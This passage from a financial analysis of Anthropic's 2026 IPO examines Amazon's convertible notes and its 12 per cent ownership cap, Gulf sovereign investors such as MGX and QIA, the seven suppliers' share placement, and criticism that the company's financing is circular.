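Just before the IPO, Amazon's remaining notes had a principal of $6.2 billion. They convert into a fixed 1,840,444,962 Class N shares, at an average price of about $3.37 of principal per share. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05, depending on the year of the note, so roughly a third of the principal must convert at the lower price.

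The table compares Amazon's fixed number of shares with the seven buyers' fixed $26.0 billion at three offering prices.

| Offering price | Shares for the seven buyers' $26.0 billion | Shares from Amazon's notes | Value of Amazon's notes as shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 371.4 million | 1,840 million | $128.8 billion |
| $74 | 351.4 million | 1,840 million | $136.2 billion |
| $83 | 313.3 million | 1,840 million | $152.8 billion |

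Each extra dollar on the share price added $1.84 billion to the value of Amazon's notes. The final price was $9 above the middle of the roadshow range, which added about $16.6 billion.

Liverance (2026) estimates in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion at the IPO* that a $1 move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's shares after the IPO by about $1.9 billion. Those shares include some from converted notes, but not the notes Amazon still holds. With those notes included, a $1 move changes the value of Amazon's claim by about $3.5 billion. The seven buyers have had a fixed number of shares since the sale closed, so they also gain when the price rises, but only by about $313 million in total for each dollar.

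Amazon also has some protection that the seven lack. If Anthropic's stock fell below about $3.37, or 96 per cent below its offering price, the remaining notes would convert at a lower price, based on a ten-day average, and Amazon would receive more shares.

### The 12 per cent cap

Amazon's notes can convert into shares only while its stake stays at or below 12 per cent of Anthropic. Amazon could have waived this cap for the IPO but chose not to. Notes covering 292.8 million shares converted at the listing. The rest, covering 1,547.7 million shares, became rollover notes, which can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by their due date.

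Amazon can own 14.6 per cent despite a 12 per cent cap almost certainly because the two percentages use different share counts. The 14.6 per cent is based on the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the placement and the basic offering. Amazon's preferred stock alone became about 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4 per cent of that total, so no notes could have converted if the cap used the same count.

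Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12 per cent of a total of about 16.1 billion. That total is more than the number of shares outstanding but less than the 18.1 billion there would be if Anthropic issued every share it might still have to. The total used for the cap therefore probably includes some shares not yet issued, such as those Anthropic may owe its employees.

A late change in Amazon's holding fits this explanation. Liverance, using the amendment of 17 November, expected Amazon to own 1.92 billion shares, or 14.7 per cent. Anthropic then added 155 million shares to the public sale, while the higher price reduced the placement by about 38 million, for a net increase of about 117 million. Twelve per cent of that is 14 million shares, and Amazon's final holding was about 16 million higher than Liverance's rounded figure.

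Without the 12 per cent cap, Amazon would own 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 per cent of Anthropic, worth about $289 billion at the offering price. All of those shares would fit under the cap only if Anthropic's total share count reached about 29 billion. Issuing shares to other investors will raise Amazon's limit slowly, by only 120 million shares for each billion issued.

Amazon could convert more of its notes sooner by selling shares. If it sold 100 million, it could convert notes into roughly 100 million new shares at the end of the quarter and own as much of Anthropic as before. According to Liverance, Amazon has said it is holding its shares.

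Amazon could also waive the cap later, and it would have a strong reason to do so before the notes fall due. The rollover notes have about $5.2 billion of principal, going by the average conversion price, but would convert into shares worth about $128 billion at $83 a share. If Amazon accepted repayment of the principal instead, it would give up nearly all of that value.

### Why the notes produced huge losses

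In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million but a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the size of the net loss to the notes, which Anthropic had to revalue as its shares rose.

Anthropic records the notes as a debt at their current value, which depends on the value of the shares it will have to hand over. Each $3.37 of principal converts into one share. When a share was worth about $25, around February, Anthropic owed about $25 per share. At the Series H price of $58.90, it owed $58.90 and had to record a loss of nearly $34 per share, even though it had paid nothing. Across 1.84 billion shares, a rough estimate of the loss is $62 billion. Google also had notes that converted into shares, which could account for some of the remainder.

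Mowshowitz dismisses the loss because Amazon was always going to convert, and points out that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same six months. He is right that the loss used no cash. Other shareholders still bear a cost, because Amazon gets a large part of the company for a small loan. A valuation based on the full 18.1 billion shares already includes that cost, so also subtracting the loss would count it twice.

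Amazon's accounts show the same rise as a gain. It valued the notes at $42.2 billion at the end of March and, according to the investment platform INDmoney, $97.9 billion in June. Before the IPO, both companies had to estimate the value. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's latest estimate was $146.2 billion and Anthropic's was $130.5 billion, a gap of $15.7 billion. The quoted share price should narrow that gap.

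Amazon keeps gains on the notes out of its reported profit until they convert. When it converted some in early 2026, about $4.5 billion of past gains moved into profit. If it treats the November conversion the same way, roughly $23 billion could move into its fourth-quarter profit, based on the offering price.

Anthropic's losses from the notes may continue, because the rollover notes are still a debt. Each $1 rise in the share price over a quarter adds about $1.5 billion to its reported loss, and each $1 fall reduces the loss by the same amount.

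### The contract with Amazon's cloud

Alongside the April promise, Anthropic made a much larger commitment to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AllMind reports that the agreement secures up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The final prospectus lists a minimum of $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, which Anthropic owes even if it uses less.

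Spread evenly, that is $11 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take about 20 months to pay Amazon as much as Amazon has invested in it in total. The Google Cloud minimum is slightly larger and covers a shorter period, so Google can expect about 50% more per year than Amazon.

AWS depends less on Anthropic than these sums suggest. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion for the third quarter, or $184 billion a year at that rate, so the minimum would be about 6 per cent of its current sales. AWS's operating margin was about 39 per cent. At that margin the contract would earn it around $4.3 billion a year in operating profit, although a customer of Anthropic's size may well have negotiated a lower price.

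Under the contract, Amazon also has commitments related to the performance of AWS chips, according to its first-quarter report, which does not give the targets. If Amazon's Trainium chips fell short, Anthropic might have a remedy, but outsiders cannot tell what it would be.

Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers through a service called Bedrock and competes with Claude through its own Nova models. Anthropic's prospectus describes the conflicts of interest with its cloud partners as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan opened an inquiry into such deals when she headed the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. She told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

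Amazon has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. In early 2026, it invested $15 billion in OpenAI and agreed to buy up to $35 billion more of its stock. Amazon must complete that purchase if OpenAI goes public or meets certain milestones, subject to other conditions. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion to its existing $38 billion commitment to AWS. Including what it has already paid, Amazon has promised OpenAI $50 billion and Anthropic $33 billion.

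### The $15 billion still to come

Amazon's remaining equity commitment is the largest publicly known among Anthropic's suppliers. Google has $10 billion left to invest after the placement, and AMD has $2.5 billion.

None of Amazon's money was available at the start. It becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to take it. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the amounts of capacity that unlock the money, so the public cannot tell how much Anthropic can draw now.

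A fall in Anthropic's revenue could delay Google's money, but it would not by itself stop Amazon's deliveries from releasing funds. But Amazon controls the pace of those deliveries, so if its data centres ran late, Anthropic would have to wait for both the capacity and the cash.

AllMind quotes the $15 billion figure from Amazon's second-quarter report. Lichtenberg and Liverance still gave Amazon's total investment as $18 billion in November, which suggests Anthropic had drawn nothing by then. Anthropic has little need to, with well over $200 billion in cash after the IPO. But the offer expires 30 months after the IPO, around May 2029, about seven years before the AWS contract ends.

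Now that Anthropic is public, Amazon can receive common stock for its money. At $83 a share, $15 billion would buy about 181 million shares. The ownership cap applies to these shares too, and Amazon already appears to be at or close to it. The agreement also provides for new convertible notes, but Amazon's description doesn't make clear whether Anthropic could still issue them after the IPO if the cap left no room for stock. Any room that opened up under the cap might have to go either to these new shares or to the rollover notes.

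## Gulf investors: money from earlier rounds and the public offering

No Gulf investor was among the seven buyers in the placement. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar had already invested in Anthropic through a bankruptcy sale and several private funding rounds. One of them, MGX of Abu Dhabi, also bought shares in the IPO. MGX now holds more Anthropic shares than Google or Nvidia bought in the placement, and it probably paid a much lower average price.

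### The FTX stake

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, was one of Anthropic's first large investors. It paid about $500 million for a stake that later funding rounds diluted to about 7.8 per cent, according to a news item from MEXC, another crypto exchange. Its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 to repay creditors, at prices that valued Anthropic at about $18 billion.

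The largest buyer was an affiliate of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. CNBC reported in March 2024, citing court filings, that the affiliate was paying about $500 million, as much as FTX had paid for its whole stake. The price was about $30 a share. Adjusted for Anthropic's ten-for-one split in September 2026, the purchase was about 167 million shares at $3 each.

CNBC also reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The shares on sale carried no votes, so the concern is very unlikely to have been Saudi voting power. It is also not obvious why Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), was more acceptable, since the UAE is also an authoritarian monarchy.

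### The 2025 memo and Qatar's investment

Anthropic at first refused to raise money directly from the Gulf, on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change of mind to employees in a memo that WIRED obtained and reported on in July 2025.

Amodei estimated that the region could supply $100 billion or more, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with the leading AI developers without some of that money. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and called this a real drawback, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

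Anthropic had opposed building very large AI data centres in the Gulf because a government has physical control over chips on its own soil. A shareholder has no such control, so in the memo Amodei was willing to accept narrow, purely financial investments. He also saw that a fund can gain influence without any formal rights, because the company does not want to disappoint an investor that might pay for the next round. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse any concessions that investors asked for.

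The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, invested about six weeks later. Anthropic named it as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Anthropic also named QIA among the investors in Series G, the $30 billion round of February 2026. The fund invested again in Series H that May, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

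Some of the Gulf money invested in Anthropic is private. *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (Rahman, 2026) lists Damac Properties, a UAE property developer, among the company's early investors.

### What MGX bought

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023 as a fund dedicated to AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, launched the fund in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX.

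MGX already owned part of Anthropic when it joined Series G. Aletihad (2026) lists it as one of five co-leads, behind the lead investors, GIC and Coatue. Despite being a co-lead, MGX probably provided a small share of the money. Two days before the round was announced, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that the firm was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $900 million would have been 3 per cent of the round.

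MGX then took part in Series H in May and bought more shares in the IPO (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). It told Bloomberg that investing across several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive. Buying in the IPO raised that average, because $83 a share was the highest price Anthropic had ever charged.

MGX bought its IPO shares at the same price as the seven suppliers. Unlike them, it presumably had to accept however many shares the underwriters allocated to it.

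### Where the $20 billion gain came from

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that price.

MGX's holding must be worth somewhat more than that $20 billion gain, because MGX paid something for the shares. At $97.17 a share, $20 billion is about 206 million shares, or 1.6 per cent of Anthropic, so MGX must own more than that.

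It also suggests that most of the gain came from shares bought before 2026. The table shows what each $1 million invested would have gained by the first-day close. The prices for 2025 and February 2026 are estimates based on Anthropic's valuations, and all are adjusted for the split.

| Purchase | Known Gulf buyers | Price per share | Gain on $1 million at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX stake, 2024 | Mubadala affiliate | about $3 | $31.4 million |
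| $13 billion round, September 2025 | QIA | about $14 | $5.9 million |
| Series G, February 2026 | MGX, QIA | about $25 | $2.9 million |
| Series H, May 2026 | MGX, QIA | $58.90 | $0.65 million |
| IPO, November 2026 | MGX | $83.00 | $0.17 million |

MGX would have had to invest nearly $7 billion in Series G, many times what Bloomberg reported, to gain $20 billion from that round alone. It would have had to invest about $31 billion in Series H, almost half the round, to gain the same amount from that round alone.

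The FTX shares are the most likely explanation. Mubadala co-founded MGX, and the investment-promotion site UAE Perspectives describes MGX's February investment as building on Mubadala's purchase in 2024. If MGX now holds those 167 million shares, they account for about $15.7 billion of the gain, and its later purchases would need to account for only the remaining $4.3 billion. No public record of such a transfer has surfaced, so this is an inference from the numbers.

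If this is correct, Anthropic received nothing for the shares that earned Abu Dhabi the most. The $500 million paid for them went to FTX's creditors. Refusing Gulf money in 2025 would have kept MGX and QIA out of the later rounds but would not have undone the 2024 sale.

Anthropic's shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November and $111.78 on 2 December (Lee, 2026, *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*). On 206 million shares, MGX's gain would have fallen from its first-day level to about $17 billion, then risen to about $23 billion. At the lower price, the shares MGX bought in the IPO were worth slightly less than it paid.

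### Votes and lock-ups

MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, can vote at least the shares it bought in the November public offering, because that offering consisted entirely of Class A stock, which carries votes. Nvidia generally cannot vote the shares it bought for $10 billion in the private placement.

The class of the older Gulf shares is less certain. Anthropic says its non-voting Class N shares belong mainly to business partners. MGX and QIA are financial investors with no known supply contract, so the shares they bought in private rounds probably became Class A. The former FTX shares had no votes in 2024 and could have ended up in either class.

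The difference matters little for control. If all 206 million of MGX's shares are Class A, MGX would have about 1.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. There are at most about 9.5 billion Class A shares, and together they have 49.9 per cent of those votes.

Lock-ups probably apply to shares from earlier rounds but not to those from the IPO. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that insiders had billions of shares still locked up. Lee expects the first release on 15 December, when up to 303 million shares could become available. Neither account shows how many of the locked-up shares, if any, belong to Gulf funds. The usual 180-day lock-up would end in mid-May 2027, within days of when the seven suppliers can first sell under Rule 144.

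People who buy in an IPO can normally sell at once, so MGX could probably have sold its newest shares on the first day. Even without a lock-up, it would struggle to sell its whole holding quickly. Its 206 million shares equal 18 per cent of the 1,127 million in Anthropic's public offering. Selling that many in a few weeks would push the price down and shrink the $20 billion gain.

### MGX's other AI investments

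All seven suppliers benefit, directly or through their customers, when Anthropic buys more computing capacity. The Gulf funds have no publicly known contract to sell it capacity and have not publicly promised to invest more, whereas Google, Amazon and AMD together still have up to $27.5 billion to provide. Anthropic also owes the suppliers many years of minimum payments and has no comparable obligation to the Gulf funds.

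MGX has an indirect interest in Anthropic's spending because it owns shares in SpaceX, which rents GPUs to Anthropic. When MGX's directors reviewed the SpaceX investment in October, they noted that SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity, which includes Anthropic's rent, was growing faster. MGX therefore gains from a cost to Anthropic, in which it also owns shares, though its share of any profit on the rent is likely to be small.

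The firm also invests in data centres directly. In October 2025 it joined a group, including the investment firm BlackRock's infrastructure business, that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers in a deal The National (2026) valued at about $40 billion. The buyers have since completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the company. In France, MGX plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral. Mistral, which competes with Anthropic, will have priority access to that capacity.

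MGX also has substantial investments in Anthropic's larger rivals. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, the fifth time it had added to its original investment in the company, and joined a $20 billion round for xAI. QIA has also invested in xAI. If customers left Claude for ChatGPT, MGX would lose money on its Anthropic shares but might recover some of it through its OpenAI investment.

Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon also back more than one AI developer, mainly to sell them chips or cloud services. Abu Dhabi created MGX for a broader purpose, to give the emirate a place in AI. MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion of commitments. Its shares in Anthropic may carry only ordinary financial rights, as Amodei requested in his memo, but the government backing MGX has its own ambitions in the industry.

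### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Critics of Gulf investment object partly to who profits, a point Amodei conceded in 2025. MGX's $20 billion gain suggests how large those profits can be. The gain came from investors willing to pay more for Anthropic's shares, so it cost the company no cash, but it adds to the wealth of a state whose citizens cannot vote out their rulers.

The security objection is stronger for MGX than for most foreign shareholders, because its chairman advises the UAE government on national security. American officials also worried about the Chinese ties of G42, MGX's other founder, before G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Such a fund might seek technical information, early access to models or support for data centres in the UAE. It might also object to Anthropic's campaigning for tighter limits on exports of AI chips, which the UAE wants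 to import in large numbers.

The objections to MGX and QIA depend on what kind of governments they serve and what those governments want from AI, more than on state ownership itself. The government of Singapore owns GIC, which led Series G and, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026), intends to remain a large shareholder. GIC's part in the round drew much less criticism.

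In essence, Anthropic replies that it can take the capital without giving up control. The voting structure supports this. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders can largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If so, a fund with about 1 per cent of the vote has little chance of imposing its wishes. Anthropic also says that the trustees' expertise includes national security. The rights listed on the cover of its 17 November amendment depend on the class of share, regardless of the holder's nationality.

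US law adds some protection. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can review investments that give a foreign investor control of an American company. If the company works with sensitive technology, the committee can also review smaller stakes that come with a board seat, access to private technical information or a role in important decisions beyond voting shares. An investor who only buys ordinary stock on an exchange gets none of these rights.

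Voting rules do not prevent the informal influence that Amodei described, which depends on Anthropic wanting more money from the investor. That influence was probably greatest in 2025, when the company was private and needed to raise tens of billions of dollars from a few very large funds. The IPO weakened it. Anthropic has roughly $248 billion in cash and can sell new shares to the public, so it could refuse a request from MGX at much less risk. If the share price collapsed while its compute bills were rising, a fund willing to invest several billion dollars would have more influence again.

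Going public also ended most of Anthropic's power to choose its shareholders. In 2024 it could keep Saudi buyers out of a private sale, but its Class A shares now trade on Nasdaq, where Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund can buy them through a broker without Anthropic's approval.

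## What the buyers gained, and whether the money is circular

The seven suppliers bought the same kind of share at the same price, but not all of them brought new money, and they earn very different amounts from Anthropic. Google and AMD were investing money they had already promised, ahead of schedule. Broadcom paid $1.0 billion and is due about $125 billion in rent, while Micron and TSMC have no known contract with Anthropic.

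### The seven purchases compared

| Buyer | Paid | Promised before? | Known payments due from Anthropic | Purchase equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Yes, within a promise of up to $40 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | 7 months of payments |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | Unclear, probably not all of it | None published; sells mainly through cloud companies | |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Yes, half of up to $5 billion | Up to 2 gigawatts of chips, value not published | |
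| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | No known promise | About $125.2 billion over five years | 2 weeks of payments |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Unclear | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 | 7 weeks of payments |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | No known promise | None known | |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | No known promise | None known | |

The last column assumes that Anthropic pays in even instalments over the life of each contract.

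The $12.5 billion from Google and AMD counted against money they had already promised, so Anthropic received it sooner but will not receive more in total. Broadcom, Micron and TSMC had made no known promise to buy shares, so their $2.5 billion was probably new money. Nvidia and Microsoft together paid the other $11.0 billion. Both had promised in November 2025 to invest, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they had already paid, so it is unclear how much of the $11.0 billion was new.

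The placement therefore brought Anthropic between $2.5 billion and $13.5 billion that no supplier had promised before. If Nvidia paid half of its promised $10 billion in February and half in November, and Microsoft was still within its own limit, the new money would be $7.5 billion.

Google, Microsoft and Broadcom together paid $12.0 billion for their shares and have contracts with Anthropic worth at least $293.7 billion. Anthropic would owe them that money even if they had bought no shares in November, so the contracts are not a return on the shares. The suppliers also have to pay for chips, buildings and power from the contract revenue.

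At Google Cloud's recent operating margin of 36 per cent, Google would earn about $44 billion from Anthropic's minimum cloud payments, more than four times what it paid for its shares in the placement. But that profit gives Google little protection against a collapse in the shares, because anything that made them worthless would probably also stop Anthropic from paying its cloud bill.

### Paper gains, after a week of losses

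Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The seven suppliers' share purchase closed the next day, when the stock ended at $88.91. The following week it fell as low as $73.85. The stock recovered on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

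| Date | Share price | Gain or loss, all seven | Google or Nvidia alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +$4.4 billion | +$1.7 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +$1.9 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | −$2.9 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +$7.3 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| 3 December | $119.68 | +$11.5 billion | +$4.4 billion |

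AMD gains a quarter as much as Google at every share price. Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft each gain a tenth as much as Google, and TSMC Partners gains a twentieth as much.

The final price of $119.68 may be slightly low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) calls it the closing price, but the article is time-stamped about three hours before the market closed. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reported that the shares rose 8.3 per cent to a record close. From $111.78 the day before, that rise would give a closing price of about $121 and add $0.4 billion to the seven companies' gain.

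These are small sums for the largest buyers. Nvidia's $4.4 billion is about what it earned in profit each week over the summer. Google's entire holding was worth about $65 billion more at $119.68 than at the offering price, and the November shares account for only 7 per cent of that increase.

The gains are also hard to turn into cash. The suppliers cannot sell on the open market under Rule 144 until about 20 May 2027. The stock rose by more than 60 per cent from its low in under two weeks, and it could fall as quickly.

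### Why a guaranteed allocation was valuable

Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* that institutions ordered about $400 billion of stock and individuals close to $100 billion. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for individuals. If individuals received the full 20 per cent, institutions received about $65 billion of stock, or 16 cents for every dollar they ordered.

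A fund that wanted $10 billion of shares and received the average allocation would have got about $1.6 billion. If it had spent the other $8.4 billion at the first-day closing price, it would have ended up with about 106 million shares, while Google and Nvidia each received 120.5 million. The difference was worth about $1.4 billion at that price. In practice the fund would have paid more than the closing price, because such a large order would push the price up.

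That estimate depends heavily on which day is used. A fund that waited could have bought below $83 the following week, when a guaranteed place in the sale was worth nothing. Padded orders also made the shortage look larger than it was, as Ehsan points out.

The suppliers gave up some flexibility in return. By 10 November, before anyone knew the price, they had signed contracts for fixed dollar amounts, Nvidia among them, while public investors could still cancel their orders. AI stocks were falling at the time. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Nasdaq 100 had lost 13 per cent since early October. Some professional investors also thought Anthropic was too expensive, including Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, who is quoted in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead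 of debut* (Krudy, 2026).

The strong demand also suggests that Anthropic did not need the suppliers to complete its fundraising. It added 155 million shares, worth $12.9 billion, to the public sale and still priced them above the range. It could probably have sold the public much of the $26.0 billion in shares that the suppliers bought, perhaps at a slightly lower price.

### The circular financing criticism

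In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that buys the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $1 billion for shares in a customer, and the customer spends $1 billion on chips that cost $250 million to make. The chipmaker reports $1 billion of sales and $750 million of gross profit. Its cash has fallen by $250 million, and it owns the shares. The profit is real if the shares hold their value, but if they become worthless, the chipmaker has given its chips away.

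The economist Dean Baker applied this criticism to Anthropic in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), on the day the placement closed. He accepts that a large company may reasonably invest in a promising customer. But he argues that much of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing comes from those companies, either directly or indirectly, because their backing makes other investors more willing to fund it. The placement could have encouraged other investors in the same way, since the public learned of it on the first day of the roadshow.

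Baker also objects that the investments make the suppliers' own results look better than they are. He calculates that about half of Amazon's profit in the first nine months of 2026 came from the rising value of its Anthropic holdings. Investors often judge a share by its price-to-earnings ratio, the price divided by a year's profit per share. Amazon's was 21, but Baker puts it close to 40 when he counts only profit from operations. For Alphabet, whose gains also came from SpaceX, he estimates that the ratio rises from roughly 15 to 20.

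These effects can now reverse quickly because Anthropic's shares trade every day. A $10 fall in the share price would cut the value of Google's stake by about $17.7 billion, compared with Alphabet's third-quarter operating income of $40.6 billion.

Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advice company deVere Group, describes a longer loop in Gibson's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial* (2026). Nvidia owns nearly $21 billion of SpaceX, which borrows money to buy Nvidia's chips. Anthropic rents those chips, and SpaceX reports the rent as AI revenue. Green accepts that some of the demand is real but says nobody knows how much of it is "the same dollars doing laps".

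This loop could end quickly, because either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Zinner puts the agreements at up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. If Anthropic canceled, Nvidia would keep the money from chips it had already sold, and SpaceX would need another tenant to help repay its debt.

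Green compares the boom to the one around 2000, when makers of telecoms equipment lent heavily to their own customers and sales soared until the customers ran out of money. The comparison fits only part of Anthropic's financing. The seven buyers own shares, so the most they can lose on the placement is the $26.0 billion they paid. Broadcom's promise to accept notes for up to $42 billion of rent, and its guarantees on debt from other lenders, are much closer to what the telecoms suppliers did.

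The valuation Green criticised was also much higher relative to revenue than the one at which Anthropic listed. He compared a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion with 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, counting every share it might have to issue, after bringing in $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months. That was still a very high price for a company with that revenue.

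Public institutions worry more about what happens if the revenue disappoints. The Bank of England has warned that circular arrangements and rising debt in AI could amplify losses. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" in which share prices fall, borrowers struggle to repay, and suppliers lose sales they had counted on, according to *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf Times. Google and Broadcom could face all three problems through their dealings with Anthropic alone.

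Losses could also reach people who never chose to invest in AI, because pension and index funds own shares in the suppliers. In December, the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) asked three researchers how a downturn would affect Americans. One of them, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, had already published *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, which he discussed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026).

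### Are the purchases too small to matter?

The $26.0 billion is about 3 per cent of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, but a much larger proportion of its revenue or of the bills due soon.

| Compared with | Amount | $26.0 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All spending commitments | $895.4 billion | 3% |
| Known contracts with Google, Microsoft and Broadcom | $293.7 billion | 9% |
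| Commitments due in the year after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | 37% |
| A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate | $67.8 billion | 38% |

The $895.4 billion combines purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed by early November. They extend over about two decades, according to Rijo. The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom come to $403.7 billion, about 45 per cent of the $895.4 billion if that total includes all four in full. Most of the rest presumably goes to other computing suppliers and data-centre owners.

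AFP counts at least $417 billion that Anthropic must pay whatever happens to its business. It equates this to nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of the first half of 2026. At the faster third-quarter pace, it would be about six years.

The suppliers' share purchases are therefore small compared with Anthropic's bills due in later years, but the money would pay for more than four months of the next year's bills.

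A better defence is that Anthropic has spent little of the money investors gave it. By Mowshowitz's count, it had used a net $10 billion or so of the $141 billion it had raised by October. According to Zinner, its spending on compute and infrastructure was about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 per cent of it a year later. Investors were paying much of that bill in early 2025, but by 2026 customers were paying enough to cover it, so Anthropic's recent purchases from its suppliers were mostly not paid for with the suppliers' own money.

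Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and also buy Claude. Neither has published how much it spends on Claude, so the circular share of Anthropic's revenue is unknown.

The defence also applies only to the past. Anthropic's cash, about $248 billion after the IPO, is much less than its commitments. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have to pay its suppliers partly with money they had invested.

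Amazon had already invested $18.0 billion in Anthropic before the IPO, and Google had probably invested $20 billion earlier in 2026. The $26 billion placement brings the suppliers' total to about $64 billion, roughly a quarter of everything Anthropic has raised. That total leaves out Google's investments before 2026 and whatever Nvidia and Microsoft paid in February. Google, Amazon and AMD have promised up to $27.5 billion more.

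Another reply is that the suppliers paid the same price as the public, so the purchase included no hidden rebate to Anthropic. When a supplier pays a customer more than fair value for something, US accounting rules generally treat the excess as a discount on the supplier's sales. If Nvidia had paid $100 for each $83 share, the extra $17 would have looked like a rebate on chips.

But the public price may be too high. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion before the IPO, about a tenth of the valuation investors paid. The suppliers also had reasons to buy that other investors lacked. A chipmaker that thought a share was worth $80 might still pay $83 if it expected a closer relationship to bring more orders.

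On this evidence, Green's charge that the same dollars are circulating between Anthropic and its suppliers does not fit Anthropic's recent sales very well. The concern about concentrated losses is stronger, because Google, Microsoft and Broadcom already depended on Anthropic's future revenue for payment under their contracts, and in November they bought shares whose value also depends on it.

### Influence without votes

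None of the seven buyers can use its placement shares to choose Anthropic's directors. The board has seven seats, according to Zinner. The founders, with 50.1 per cent of the vote, decide who fills three of them, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four.

The suppliers' contracts give them more power than their shares do. Google can defer money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, and Broadcom can demand much of the remaining rent after certain defaults. When Amazon's old loans to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can subtract them from what it owes Anthropic under some commercial agreements.

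Anthropic also cannot end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft unless the supplier commits a serious breach, though it can drop the parts of the Microsoft contract that cover capacity Microsoft never delivers. Its bargaining power comes mainly from orders it has not yet placed.

A supplier could put pressure on Anthropic without using any contractual right, by delivering to other customers first. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term deals, which it said cost "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. If a late delivery forced it to buy short-term capacity again, its margins would fall within weeks. No public evidence shows that any supplier has deliberately delayed deliveries to put pressure on Anthropic.

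Most suppliers also have something to lose from such pressure. Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027, so a dispute would hurt both companies.

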